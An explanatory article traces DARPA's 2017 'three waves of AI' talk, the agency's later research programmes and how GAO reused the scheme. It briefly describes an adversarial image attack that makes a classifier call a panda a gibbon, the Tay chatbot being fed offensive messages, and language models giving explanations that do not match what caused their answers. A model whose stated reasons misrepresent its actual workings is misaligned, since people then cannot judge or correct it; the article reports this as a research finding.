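# DARPA's "three waves of AI" and how the account has fared since 2017

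## What the 2017 talk said and where it came from

The "three waves of AI" scheme sorts artificial intelligence systems by how they get their knowledge. In the first wave, handcrafted knowledge, human experts write rules and a computer reasons over them. In the second, statistical learning, engineers design a statistical model and train it on many examples. The third, contextual adaptation, was a forecast and a research goal. Its systems would build explanatory models of how the world works and use them to learn and reason in new situations. The computer scientist John Launchbury set out the scheme in a sixteen-minute video that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) released in February 2017.

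DARPA funds high-risk research for the US military. It was founded in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and describes its mission as creating and preventing "technological surprise". It has funded AI since about the early 1960s, as one of its officials recalled in an interview with CSIS, a Washington think tank (*The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*). Launchbury directed its Information Innovation Office, which worked mostly on software and algorithms. DARPA renamed the office the Information Processing Techniques Office in May 2026 (DARPA, 2026). An official there told Federal Times (*What is the I2O and how does it fit in*, 2015) that a project is not a DARPA problem if its costs and benefits can be fully worked out in advance, and those of the third wave could not be.

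Launchbury joined DARPA in July 2014 and took over the office in September 2015, according to the biography in 33rd Square's *DARPA's Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He came from Galois, a company he founded in 1999 to make software more trustworthy using mathematical methods. His academic work was on programming languages.

### From office briefing to public video

Launchbury says in the abstract of a later talk, posted by Galois as *John Launchbury: The Trajectory of AI* (2023), that he began talking about three waves in 2015, partly to make sense of the burst of machine learning then under way and partly to put his office's research portfolio into context. On 2 May 2016, Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told an Atlantic Council audience that the agency was applying the first two waves and investing in the hope of creating a third, according to Defense One's *Pentagon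 research chief* (2016). She wanted machines that could explain themselves and state their limits, help people build causal models of the world, and apply what they learned in one domain to another.

In September 2016, a machine-learning researcher who had heard Launchbury's version summarised it on a blog, adding that the third wave had no settled name yet. The US government's national AI research plan of October 2016 also described the field in three waves. On 12 December 2016, Prabhakar gave the closing keynote at a workshop in Washington, listed in the agenda of the National Academies' *Robotics and Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Prabhakar's slides, *Powerful But Limited*, are nearly the same as those in the video, with the same definitions, desert race and comic failures. The video was out by 22 February 2017, when Lifeboat Foundation's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*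 (2017) reposted the agency's description of it. Launchbury also turned the talk into an article, Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*. It refers to a contest from August 2016 as taking place "this year", so the script is probably a little older than the video.

The scheme was a briefing about a research portfolio before it became a public account of AI, and its forecast of a third wave partly described work the office was already funding. DARPA issued the call for proposals in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) on 10 August 2016, half a year before the video presented self-explaining machines as a future development.

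### Four abilities

Launchbury defines AI as "a programmed ability to process information" and rates each wave on four abilities. The definitions in this table follow Prabhakar's slides, and the ratings follow Launchbury's article.

| Ability | Meaning | First wave | Second wave | Third wave, as hoped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving | Taking in rich, complex and subtle information | Poor | Strong | Perceives the world in terms of its model |
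| Learning | Learning within an environment | None | Strong, given much data | Learns from few examples, and learns how to structure the model |
| Abstracting | Creating new meanings | None | Nothing new | "May even start to" abstract |
| Reasoning | Planning and deciding | Strong, in narrow domains | Minimal | Uses its model to reason and decide |

These are one expert's judgements, and Launchbury cites no test or score to support them. Abstraction is the least clearly defined of the four. On Prabhakar's slides it means creating new meanings. Launchbury first describes it as applying knowledge found at one level to another, and later as carrying knowledge from one domain to another. Opus Research's *DARPA's latest take on AI illuminates the course of intelligent assistance* (2017) took it to mean adapting to new situations and understanding context. A machine could do one of these and fail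 at another. Within weeks, one reader commenting on a blog post, *DARPA three waves of AI* (2017), complained that the presentation never defines abstraction well, and another noticed that the slide rates even the third wave only "lukewarm" on it.

### The first wave: rules that experts write

TurboTax, the American tax-return program, is Launchbury's clearest example of handcrafted knowledge. Tax lawyers and accountants turn the tax code into rules, and the program applies them to the figures from a worker's wage statement. Scheduling, logistics and chess programs belong to the same category. Such a program reasons reliably over the facts it receives, but it can't perceive anything beyond them or learn from the cases it processes.

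Launchbury thought first-wave technology was still useful, and he credited it with the success of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a DARPA contest that held its final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. Seven teams had to build machines that could reason about software flaws, write patches and deploy them on a network in real time. Prabhakar (2016) told a Senate subcommittee that April, in *Strategy and Implementation of the Department of Defense's Technology Offsets Initiative*, that people typically need months or years to find and patch a flaw.

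Launchbury said rules broke down in the natural world, and his example was DARPA's desert race for driverless cars. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the first vehicle to finish a 142-mile off-road course in California. None finished, and the best got less than eight miles. According to Prabhakar's slides, the cars followed their satellite waypoints accurately but either missed obstacles or detected ones that weren't there. Launchbury said their vision systems could not distinguish a rock from a shadow. A year later five vehicles completed a slightly shorter but harder course. Teams had adopted probabilistic methods, which weigh uncertain sensor readings against one another to estimate where the ground is drivable. In *DARPA and the Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Defense Media Network, 2018), John Everett adds that the successful teams used neural networks to help distinguish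 boulders from shadows.

The race is an illustration rather than a controlled comparison, because the teams also had another year to improve everything else on their vehicles. Still, the new methods directly addressed the fault that Launchbury blamed for the failures in 2004.

### The second wave: clumps, folds and corrections

Launchbury spent more time explaining how statistical learning works than on anything else. He started with the manifold hypothesis, a claim about the shape of natural data.

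A scan of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, can be recorded as 784 brightness values, so the whole image is a single point in a space of 784 dimensions. (The figure comes from a blogger's walk through the slides, *DARPA's perspective on AI* (2017).) Almost every point in that space is a picture of grey static. Images of a handwritten 2 occupy a tiny, connected part of it, so you can slant or thicken a 2 in small steps and get only other 2s along the way. Such a clump is roughly a manifold, a smooth shape with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper crumpled up in a three-dimensional room. According to the hypothesis, faces, vowels and digits all form clumps like this. Recognising a digit then means working out which clump it belongs to. This is difficult because the clumps wind around one another, and nobody can write down in terms of pixel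 values where one stops and the next begins.

A neural network pulls them apart by what Launchbury calls stretching and squashing the space. A toy case shows why that helps. Suppose class A has two members, at −1 and 1 on a line, and class B has one member, at 0. A single cut cannot separate them, because wherever you make it, the B at 0 shares a side with at least one A. Now square every number. Both members of A land on 1, B stays at 0, and a cut at 0.5 does the job. Squaring has folded the line in half. Network layers usually make cruder folds than this. A common one replaces negative numbers with zero, and two such units side by side, one taking x and the other −x, add up to

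max(0, x) + max(0, −x) = |x|,

which also sends both members of A to 1 and leaves B at 0. A deep network stacks many such steps. Launchbury speaks of perhaps twenty layers, with the classes cleanly apart by the last.

Engineers set the folds by training the network rather than choosing them by hand. They start the network with random numbers, push an example through, compare the answer with the right one, and adjust the numbers slightly to bring the answer closer. They repeat this 50,000 or 100,000 times. In the toy case, suppose the network computes wx² and w starts at 0.2. A member of A scores 0.2, which is on the wrong side of the cut. The score should be 1, so the error is 0.8. Adding half the error to w raises it to 0.6, which puts the score on the right side, and two more corrections raise w to 0.8 and then 0.9. B scores 0 throughout. A real network has a vast number of adjustable values,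 and a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how to change each of them.

Launchbury called neural networks "spreadsheets on steroids" because they consist of cells of simple arithmetic, with each layer feeding the next. He wanted to counter the idea that computers just learn things, since engineers put a great deal of skill into designing the model and tuning it to the data. He also called the results astonishingly powerful. DARPA was using the technology to track cyberattacks through networks, allocate radio frequencies, and steer Sea Hunter, a crewless ship that could spend months at sea.

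The geometry explains the high marks for perceiving and learning. It explains the low mark on reasoning less well, because nothing about a stack of folds shows that it cannot carry out a chain of inference. "Minimal reasoning ability" was an observation about the systems of 2016, and the talk did not distinguish it from what the geometry implied.

### "Statistically impressive, but individually unreliable"

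Launchbury used three failures to argue that the second wave was not enough. In one, a machine had captioned a photograph "A young boy is holding a baseball bat." Breaking Defense's *Jammers, not Terminators* (2016) described the picture as a fat-cheeked baby clutching a toothbrush, after Prabhakar showed it at the Atlantic Council. Prabhakar had just shown a correct caption for a photograph of a construction worker in an orange vest. The worry was that such systems make mistakes no human would make.

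The next example was a vision system that correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. An engineer worked backwards through the network's calculations to design a faint pattern, then added it to the image. The two pictures look identical to a person, but the system labelled the altered one a gibbon with 99% certainty. The last example was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. People deliberately sent it offensive messages, it began producing them too, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours.

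Launchbury called second-wave systems "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable". A classifier that is right 99% of the time will get about 100 of 10,000 images wrong, but you can't tell which 100 from the accuracy figure. You can often guess which images a human colleague will get wrong, because people make mistakes on blurred or unusual cases. The toothbrush that the system misidentified was neither blurred nor unusual. Such unpredictable errors are tolerable when sorting holiday photographs but much less so in a weapon. The Breaking Defense reporter imagined an armed robot that mistakes a civilian's broom for a rifle.

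The phrase fits the caption better than it fits the other two cases. The panda error required an attacker who knew the network's calculations, and Tay worked much as its designers intended, but with data they had failed to guard. Launchbury drew a separate lesson from Tay, that skewed training data makes a system adapt badly. The panda case is still relevant to reliability, because if a system can be 99% certain that a panda is a gibbon, its confidence score is not a safe way to identify wrong answers.

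### The third wave: a cat and a handwritten four

Prabhakar's slides define the third wave as systems that "construct explanatory models for classes of real-world phenomena", learn and reason as they meet new tasks, and communicate naturally with people. Launchbury explained it with two rather different examples.

In the first example, someone shows a classifier a picture of a cat, and it labels the picture "cat." Asked why, a second-wave system could only report that "cat" had the highest calculated probability. Launchbury wanted an answer that mentions ears, paws and fur. Gunning's later DARPA slide deck, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA*, draws the same contrast between "This is a cat (p = .93)" and a list of features. The purpose, Gunning explains, is to give users the reasons so they can judge when to trust the system and how to correct it.

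Requiring a list of features asks for little, and the list may not reflect what happened inside the machine. *DARPA three waves of AI* pointed out that people's explanations have the same limitation. If someone asks how you recognised a cat, you talk about fur and shape, not early processing in your visual cortex, and your account is at best well correlated with what your neurons did. *Third Wave AI?*, on the blog Conscious Entities, raised the separate concern that requiring machines to give reasons humans can understand could limit them to what humans already understand. Chess computers, for example, already play strategies too intricate for anyone to grasp intuitively.

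Launchbury's second example is much closer to an explanatory model in the full sense, an internal account of how something comes about. Instead of learning what the pixels of each digit look like, the system has a model of how a hand moves across the page to draw a zero, a one, a two. Given an image, it asks how well each model accounts for it. Launchbury put this in words only, but it has a standard mathematical form. The system chooses the digit c that maximises

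p(image | c) p(c).

Here p(image | c) is the probability that someone trying to write the digit c would produce this image, and p(c) is the probability of c before seeing the image. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to the probability of c given the image, so the digit with the largest product is the most probable one.

Suppose, for example, that a scrawl could be a 4 or a 9, and the pen model gives the image probability 0.03 if the writer meant a 4 and 0.02 if a 9. When the two digits are equally common, the system picks 4. But if nines are twice as common as fours in this column of the form, the products become 0.03 × 1/3 = 0.010 for the 4 and 0.02 × 2/3 ≈ 0.013 for the 9, so the system picks 9. Context enters through p(c), and the system could give each factor as a reason for its choice.

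With such a model, one or two examples might also be enough. A second-wave network needs thousands of fours to learn which differences between them don't matter, such as the slant, the thickness of the line or a wobble in the stroke. A model of the hand already covers that variation, which is the same for every character. To learn a new character, the system needs only the order and direction of its strokes, and a single clear example may reveal those. Launchbury said he would soon get bored if teaching his own child to write took 50,000 lessons, and that a person may need only one or two examples.

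The handwriting model does need fewer training examples, but partly because it starts with knowledge about hands. That knowledge must come either from engineers, which makes it handcrafted again, or from a great deal of earlier learning. Launchbury expected third-wave systems to learn over time how to structure such models themselves, but the handwriting example does not show this. Large language models later learned to pick up tasks from a few examples in a different way.

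### Waves or methods?

*Third Wave AI?* also criticised the framework itself, calling it "a bit of a rhetorical trick". The three waves compress a long and contentious history, leaving out the dead ends and the periods when AI fell out of favour. And because a third wave naturally follows a second, audiences ask when it will arrive and who will build it, when they should ask whether anyone can build it, and how.

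The history of AI does not fit the scheme neatly. Machine learning is nearly as old as AI itself. The early cases in *DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020) include the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, and Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959. In 1985 DARPA funded two teams to build self-driving vehicles, and both used neural networks to find the edges of the road, twenty years before the race that Launchbury used to introduce the second wave. Leaves and muddy tyre tracks confused those systems, which Everett blames on the weak hardware of the time. Writers who use the scheme also disagree about when the second wave began. DARPA (2018), announcing its AI Next research campaign, dated it to the 1990s, while *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) dates it to around 2012.

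The overlap in the waves' dates hardly matters if the waves are kinds of method that coexist, and Launchbury's talk partly supports that reading. He said that the first wave was "still hot" and that the two existing waves would not be sufficient by themselves, so researchers needed to bring them together. Sea Hunter already combined the two, according to 33rd Square, and Everett's account a year later describes the next wave as a combination of first-wave and second-wave techniques.

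The complaint about inevitability is harder to answer. Rule-based systems reason well but perceive badly, and the statistical systems of 2016 did the reverse, so combining the two looks attractive on a chart with four bars. The chart doesn't show how to combine them. The closest the talk comes to a method is the handwriting model, which covers one narrow skill that people understand unusually well. Launchbury acknowledged that building such systems in general would take "a whole lot of work".

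## AI Next and the research DARPA funded for a third wave

DARPA funded that work through AI Next, a campaign of more than $2 billion for new and existing programmes. Its director, Steven Walker, announced the campaign on 7 September 2018 at the close of the agency's sixtieth-anniversary symposium. DARPA called it a multi-year investment without saying how many years. For comparison, the agency requested a budget of $3.4 billion for 2019 alone, according to a presentation that October by Walker's deputy, Peter Highnam (2018).

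Accounts of the campaign differ on how many programmes it covered, mostly because DARPA published three different counts. More than 20 programmes aimed to go beyond second-wave methods. More than 60 used AI in some way, for instance to share radio spectrum or patch software. The $2 billion portfolio comprised "some 50 new and existing programs", according to a timeline on DARPA's website. Mobility Engineering's *DARPA Invests Big in Its AI Portfolio* applied the figure of 20 to the whole $2 billion, which overstates the campaign's focus on third-wave research.

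### What the money was for

Much of AI Next was about the second wave. DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* divides the work into five areas. The first was applying AI to new jobs, such as vetting a security clearance in a week or accrediting a software system in a day. DARPA thought known techniques could probably handle the accrediting. Three more areas dealt with machine learning's poorly understood failures, its vulnerability to attackers, and its excessive need for power and labelled data. Only the fifth, "next generation AI", covered explanation and common sense.

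Highnam described a similar balance to reporters in July 2019, according to DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare* (2019), a news item on a Pentagon information service. He named three thrusts: making second-wave systems more robust, applying them aggressively to new problems, and further examining third-wave technologies. "We haven't completed the second wave of technologies," he said. Neither account breaks down the $2 billion by wave.

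Highnam also gave the waves one-word names: describe, recognize and explain. Using "explain" in place of "contextual adaptation" blurs the difference between Launchbury's two examples, the cat and the handwritten 4. Engineers can attach a tool to an ordinary image classifier that highlights the pixels behind its answer, but the classifier still has no model of anything. DARPA's Explainable AI programme did a lot of this kind of work. Scherlis (2020) summed the programme up as "Explain second wave AI" in *AI*, a slide deck from his time as head of Launchbury's old office.

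The part of the campaign aimed most directly at the third wave was AI Exploration, a set of small, quick projects that DARPA had launched two months before AI Next. *Accelerating the Exploration of Promising Artificial Intelligence Concepts* (2018) offered up to $1 million per award. Projects would start within three months of the agency advertising a topic, and researchers then had 18 months to establish whether the idea was feasible. Highnam hoped that successful projects would lead to larger programmes. The solicitation, DARPA's *AI Exploration* (2018), came seventeen months after Launchbury's video and still invited studies of what third-wave technologies "could be".

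### Explainable AI

Explainable AI began in May 2017, more than a year before AI Next, and ran for about four years. Its premise was that deep neural networks, then the most accurate methods, were also the hardest to explain. Matt Turek, who took over the programme from David Gunning, described its three strategies in slides from July 2021. Some teams modified neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise. Others replaced them with models whose structure people could read, such as causal models. A third group treated the system as a black box, varied its inputs and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour.

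The teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people, most of them working unsupervised online. Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that people preferred systems that gave reasons. The task had to be hard enough for an explanation to be useful, and the effort of interpreting one could make people perform worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong.

In one study, radiologists looked at chest scans alongside examples chosen to teach them how an algorithm identified a collapsed lung. They could then predict the algorithm's answer more effectively than the condition itself. This result serves the programme's aim of helping people judge a machine, but it is not evidence of better diagnosis. Another technique, guided zoom, compared the parts of an image that led to a classifier's answer with the evidence the classifier had relied on in training, and used the comparison to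 correct mistakes. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

The most instructive result came from a failure described in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021). The team trained an agent to play Amidar, an old video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent usually finished all or most of the first level, and it seemed to dodge enemies at the last moment. The team wanted to generate explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and would otherwise have kept going". To check such claims, they changed one thing about the game at a time and watched what the agent did.

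The agent's score plummeted when the team marked part of the board as already visited, or even removed every enemy. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had no general rule about enemies that an explanation could report. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what to do in any other scene. Someone who only watched the agent play could easily have written a convincing but false explanation of its tactics.

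More varied training reduced the problem. In CoinRun, a game designed to provide many level variants, the same learning method handled 80% of new variants after training on 10,000, and a rival method handled 90%.

The team eventually showed that explanations can help. In a small scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II, players defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI. After studying explanations of the AI's past moves, players better understood when to rely on it and scored higher. The team found no evidence of significant improvement without the explanations. An earlier, more complicated scenario had worked poorly because non-experts could not learn enough about the AI's behaviour in about an hour.

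Language models have since achieved part of this programme's goal. They can give a fluent reason for almost any answer, with no special interface. But in the 2024 CSIS interview, host Gregory Allen pointed out that such a reason often does not resemble what caused the answer, and Turek agreed that much work remained. The Amidar team had found that they could catch a false explanation by changing the circumstances and checking whether the behaviour changed as the explanation implied.

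### Machine Common Sense

Gunning's next programme was closer to what Launchbury had asked for. Gunning told Defense One (*DARPA wants AI with common sense*, 2018) that the lack of common sense was one of the biggest barriers between narrow AI and something more general. DARPA's solicitation, *Machine Common Sense (MCS)* (2018), gave knowing whether an elephant can fit through a doorway as an example of common sense. It set out two strategies for a four-year programme, planned to start in June 2019.

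The first was to build a system that learns from experience, like a child, and matches the abilities of an 18-month-old. Developmental psychologists often test infants by showing them something impossible, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring their surprise. DARPA wanted its systems to produce a comparable surprise signal, learn about new objects and solve problems. By the fourth year, they were supposed to match infants on 80% of the prediction milestones and 50% of the problem-solving milestones.

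The second strategy was to build a system that learns by reading the web, "like a research librarian", and collects everyday knowledge. DARPA planned to test it on five sets of questions, four mainly in text and one based on images. The target rose from 50% correct in the first year to 80% in the fourth.

A general-purpose language model passed the text targets early. In *UNICORN on RAINBOW*, Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) further trained the 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5 on collections of common-sense questions. Machine Common Sense funded part of the research, and the results came out in March 2021, less than two years after the program's planned start. This table compares them with those of a much smaller T5 that the team trained on each test separately. The smaller model's scores are from development questions, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

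| Test | What it asks for | Small T5 (770 million parameters) | Unicorn (11 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The most plausible ending to a short passage | 82.8% | 93.9% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| αNLI | The best explanation linking the start and end of a story | 77.8% | 87.3% |
| Social IQa | How people behave and react | 73.8% | 83.2% |

HellaSwag is the successor to the test named in the solicitation, and the other three tests match the solicitation directly. Lourie and colleagues did not cover the image questions, but the small model was already near or above the fourth-year target without the kind of knowledge store DARPA had in mind. When the team also trained it on two large databases of common-sense facts, its results clearly improved only on the social questions. They suggest that the databases' format may have been too different from that of the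 questions for the knowledge to carry over. In June 2022 the programme's researchers were still building a symbolic knowledge base, this time with machines writing the entries.

High scores on multiple-choice questions are weaker evidence than they look, because models can exploit statistical quirks in how people write the wrong answers. Most of the test makers had filtered out easily predicted questions for that reason. The training also used far more examples than Launchbury's child needed. On a further common-sense test, training on the other collections reduced the number of examples required for the same score, but only from about 10,000 to about 5,000.

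The infant strategy had a more mixed record. One of the programme's evaluation teams built a test of whether machines understand other agents' goals and preferences, as babies do by the end of their first year. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021) found in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* that recent deep-learning models failed to reason like infants. The systems they tested are old now, so the result is little evidence about today's models. It does show that machines succeeded on the text questions before they succeeded on at least one of the infant tests.

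Robots did better. DARPA (2022) reported that a four-legged robot from the University of California, Berkeley, had learned in simulation to adjust to changing ground using only its sense of its own movement. A two-legged robot called Cassie learned to carry shifting loads, such as sloshing liquid, for several minutes on a treadmill; before the training, it fell over immediately. A robot hand grasped unfamiliar objects with more than 93% success, compared with 78% for existing methods. These skills are useful, but they are not the infant milestones in the solicitation, so they don't show how close the programme came to its targets.

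Later work under the same programme borrowed directly from language models. DARPA's slides for prospective contractors, *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day* (2024), describe a humanoid robot that treats sensor readings and movements as a sequence, like the words in a sentence, and predicts what comes next. After training on 27 hours of simulated walking, it could follow commands that were not in the data, including walking backwards. The programme had set out to copy a child's development, but this result, one of its more striking, came from applying a second-wave method to a new kind of data.

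### Learning without forgetting

Another programme, Lifelong Learning Machines, addressed a problem that making language models bigger did not solve. An ordinary neural network is trained before anyone uses it. If engineers train one to tell tanks from trucks and later train it only on ships, the later training changes the same weights that it uses for tanks, and none of the new examples corrects for this. The network may lose its old skill, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The programme looked for ways to let machines learn during use without this loss, as Everett explains in *A Protean Technology*.

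In 2023 Launchbury's old office predicted that industry would build language models that learn continually. In slides from November 2024, the office recorded the outcome as "No". Developers were instead using retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input. This gives the model new information for one answer but does not change its weights. According to the slides, irrelevant documents could confuse these systems, which also sometimes answered when they should have declined.

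### What became of the label

DARPA now describes AI Next as complete on the programme's web page. In 2023 the agency followed it with AI Forward, an initiative on trustworthy AI for national security. Turek told CSIS in March 2024 that about 70% of DARPA's programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy in some form.

In that interview, Turek said he had never been more uncertain about the right technical approach, and he doubted that larger models and more data would guarantee human-level intelligence. He wanted to hedge by putting part of the portfolio into hybrids of statistical and symbolic methods, which might need less data, be easier to inspect, and run on military devices with no connection to a data centre. His example was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to find and fix software flaws, where he thought strong entries might pair large language models with older symbolic tools.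 Launchbury had also wanted researchers to combine the first two waves, but Turek did not mention waves and presented the combination as one of several approaches to pursue, not as the next stage of AI.

The office made a similar argument that November. "We don't believe the scaling hypothesis is all you need," it wrote in its slides on AI strategy, citing a study in which only 12% of GPT-4's plans worked. GPT-4 is now several generations old. The slides list a programme on neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit rules or logic, and three AI Exploration projects, one of them on an autonomous scientist. In the later section on software security, DARPA proposes to use "formal methods and 3rd-wave AI" to make programs easier to understand and repair, but the strategy for AI itself does not use the term "third wave". Formal methods, the field Launchbury came from, are mathematical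 techniques for proving that software behaves as intended.

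## How the three waves entered government documents

Outside DARPA, officials mostly used the three waves to explain AI to people who would not be building it. The scheme first appeared in a White House research plan as a short history of the field, and auditors later used it in place of a definition of AI in reports to Congress. Descriptions of the first two waves changed little between documents, but descriptions of the third changed more because nobody could check them against a working system.

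### The 2016 research plan and its updates

The earliest of these documents, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (October 2016), predates Launchbury's video. It set priorities for federally funded research, above all research that companies were unlikely to pay for. Its chapter on the state of AI divides the field's history into "three technology waves". It associates the first mainly with the rule-based expert systems of the 1980s, dates the second from the 2000s, and places the field at the time in "the beginning stages of a possible third wave".

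The chapter gives no source for this history. The plan credits DARPA elsewhere with the research that became Apple's Siri, but not with the waves. Even so, the waves almost certainly came from DARPA. Launchbury was DARPA's member of the task force that developed the plan. The plan also expresses hope for systems that "construct explanatory models for classes of real world phenomena", which is the definition on the slides Prabhakar showed that December. GAO, the audit office discussed below, later cited Launchbury's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* and dated it to 3 October 2016, ten days before the plan's covering letter.

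The task force changed only the description of the third wave. Launchbury called it contextual adaptation, but the plan describes it as "explanatory and general AI technologies" that would move beyond systems built for single tasks. A few pages later, the plan defines general AI as having the flexibility of human intelligence across many kinds of thinking, and reports that most researchers thought it was decades away. The plan's third wave also includes nearer-term work on an "explanation and correction interface" for existing learned models, and DARPA had asked for proposals on explainable AI two months before the plan came out.

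The plan makes modest use of the waves, to introduce a list of what AI still did badly: image recognition needed people to label thousands of examples, and machines were confused by scenes with overlapping objects that children could understand. Some of the plan's research priorities address these gaps. Under "human-like AI", for instance, it calls for systems that explain themselves and learn from a few examples. It notes that a Go master has played a few thousand games, while a person would need hundreds of years to play as many as AlphaGo did in training. But the plan's seven strategies are not organised by wave, and they also cover shared datasets, technical standards and the workforce. The plan leaves each agency to set its own research agenda, so it does not commit the government to building a third wave.

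The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), an update, reprints the original wording of all seven strategies but omits the chapter on the state of AI, which contained the history of the waves. A sidebar describes DARPA's AI Next campaign, including its work on explanation and common sense, but does not call any of it third-wave.

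Prabhakar, by then director of the White House science office, chaired the committee behind the next version, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). The update does not restore the history of the waves. It instead discusses foundation models, systems such as GPT-4 that learn from large amounts of unlabelled data and that developers can adapt to many uses. It calls their emergence "a development toward scalable general-purpose AI".

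This is a considerable change from the 2016 plan, which placed generality in the third wave. Foundation models get their abilities from statistical learning, so they belong to the second wave in Launchbury's scheme. Explanation was still an open problem, and the 2023 update calls for research on interpreting these models' outputs, as well as on their fabrications and biases.

### GAO's stand-in for a definition

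The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, used the scheme more often and for longer. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2018) grew out of a two-day forum with 21 experts on cybersecurity, automated vehicles, criminal justice and financial services. GAO found no generally accepted definition of AI, so it summarised four from a standard textbook. It then offered the waves as another way to understand the subject, fairly calling them "one conceptualization". A figure compares the waves on Launchbury's four abilities, and GAO credits him.

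GAO was less careful in describing the third wave. Launchbury had suggested only that such systems "may even start to" abstract, but GAO wrote in the present tense that third-wave technologies combine the strengths of the first two waves and "are also capable of contextual sophistication, abstraction, and explanation". Following Launchbury, it added that the third wave was just beginning and needed more research. GAO then discussed explainable AI, which some forum participants wanted studied further.

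In June 2018 GAO's chief scientist presented the scheme at a hearing of two House science subcommittees. The written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (Persons, 2018), repeats the account of the waves almost word for word but omits the four textbook definitions. The three waves, one option among several in March, were now the main explanation of AI that legislators received.

A year later GAO used the term for something much more ambitious. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a blog post published on 29 August, the date on which the software Skynet becomes self-aware in the film *Terminator 2*. GAO wrote that anything like Skynet would need "broad reasoning abilities, sometimes called third-wave AI", which were "highly unlikely in the foreseeable future". Seventeen months earlier GAO had reported that the third wave was just beginning. Both statements can be true only if the meaning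 of the term had changed. A program that adapts to a new situation and gives its reasons is much less capable than Skynet, so anyone judging the forecast has to decide which of the two GAO meant.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Framework*, from June 2021, gives auditors questions to ask about an agency's AI systems. Congress had recently written a definition of AI into law, but GAO preferred a broader set of characteristics and reprinted the three waves. The two accounts conflict on abstraction. Under the law, AI systems in general "abstract such perceptions into models", whereas in GAO's text abstraction is something that the third wave adds. Launchbury had never settled what he meant by the word, and the ambiguity carried over into GAO's framework four years later. FedScoop, a trade news site, attributed "Wave 3: contextual adaptation" to DARPA in its coverage of the framework,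 but GAO's own text cites GAO's 2018 report.

### "Waves or types"

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (February 2022), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee on AI for weapon systems, uses the phrase "three waves or types of AI". "Types" is the better word, since rule-based and learning systems exist side by side. GAO still kept the sequence, describing expert knowledge as the oldest type, machine learning as the current one and contextual adaptation as a "potential future type".

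The scheme is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. GAO mainly argues that buying AI differs from buying ordinary software because ordinary software follows fixed instructions, while AI learns to improve at its task. Yet its example of the first type of AI is an aircraft-maintenance program that diagnoses faults using rules written by maintenance professionals, which is ordinary software by GAO's own distinction. GAO avoids this problem by specifying in a footnote that "AI" in the report means machine learning unless otherwise noted, but that largely excludes two of the three types listed at the start of the report.

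GAO also wrote that the field moved into machine learning around the 1950s, half a century before the 2016 plan's date for the second wave.

On the third type, GAO cited a Stanford University study panel's view that AI had not yet reached "contextual adaptation or general AI". Officials at the Army Research Laboratory told GAO that developers still had to carefully program or train the military's systems for every situation they would face. The officials' statement is more useful than the comparison with general AI because it directly addresses whether systems can adapt.

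GAO's more recent reports classify AI differently. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on federal agencies' use of generative AI, which grew ninefold between 2023 and 2024, defines the technology by what it can create, such as text, images, audio and video. The background section of *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists capabilities such as machine learning, deep learning and computer vision, and describes a shift from "conventional AI systems that classify or predict" to generative and frontier models. It groups online tax preparation, the classic first-wave example, with facial recognition, a second-wave example, and contrasts both with "more advanced" generative systems. This account replaces the distinction between written rules and learned patterns with one between recognising things and producing them, which the 2017 talk did not draw.

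These categories suit GAO's review better. GAO was reviewing 13 AI purchases by four agencies, and it chose the purchases partly to cover different capabilities. An auditor can establish whether an agency has bought a computer-vision system much more easily than whether it has bought contextual adaptation.

### The ship that changed waves

The example of a crewless ship shows how the meaning of "third wave" shifted. GAO's 2018 description of the ship closely matches Sea Hunter, which Launchbury gave as an example of the second wave, though GAO's reports do not name the ship.

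| Source | Wave | What the ship does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchbury's talk, 2017 | Second | Spends months at sea without a crew | A current DARPA project |
| GAO, March 2018 | Third | Navigates for a few months without human intervention, senses other ships, follows sea lanes and carries out necessary tasks | "An example" |
| GAO, February 2022 | Third | Copes with bad weather or contested waters outside its training, and plans and carries out missions much as a human would | "A potential example" |

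GAO does not explain why it put the ship in the third wave in 2018. One likely reason is that it summarized that wave as a combination of the first two, and Sea Hunter did combine them. But GAO also required abstraction and explanation, and nothing it wrote about the ship involves either. The same report puts self-driving cars in the second wave. A car also has to sense other vehicles and keep to its lane, usually with much less room and time to react, so the ship's placement in a later wave is hard to explain.

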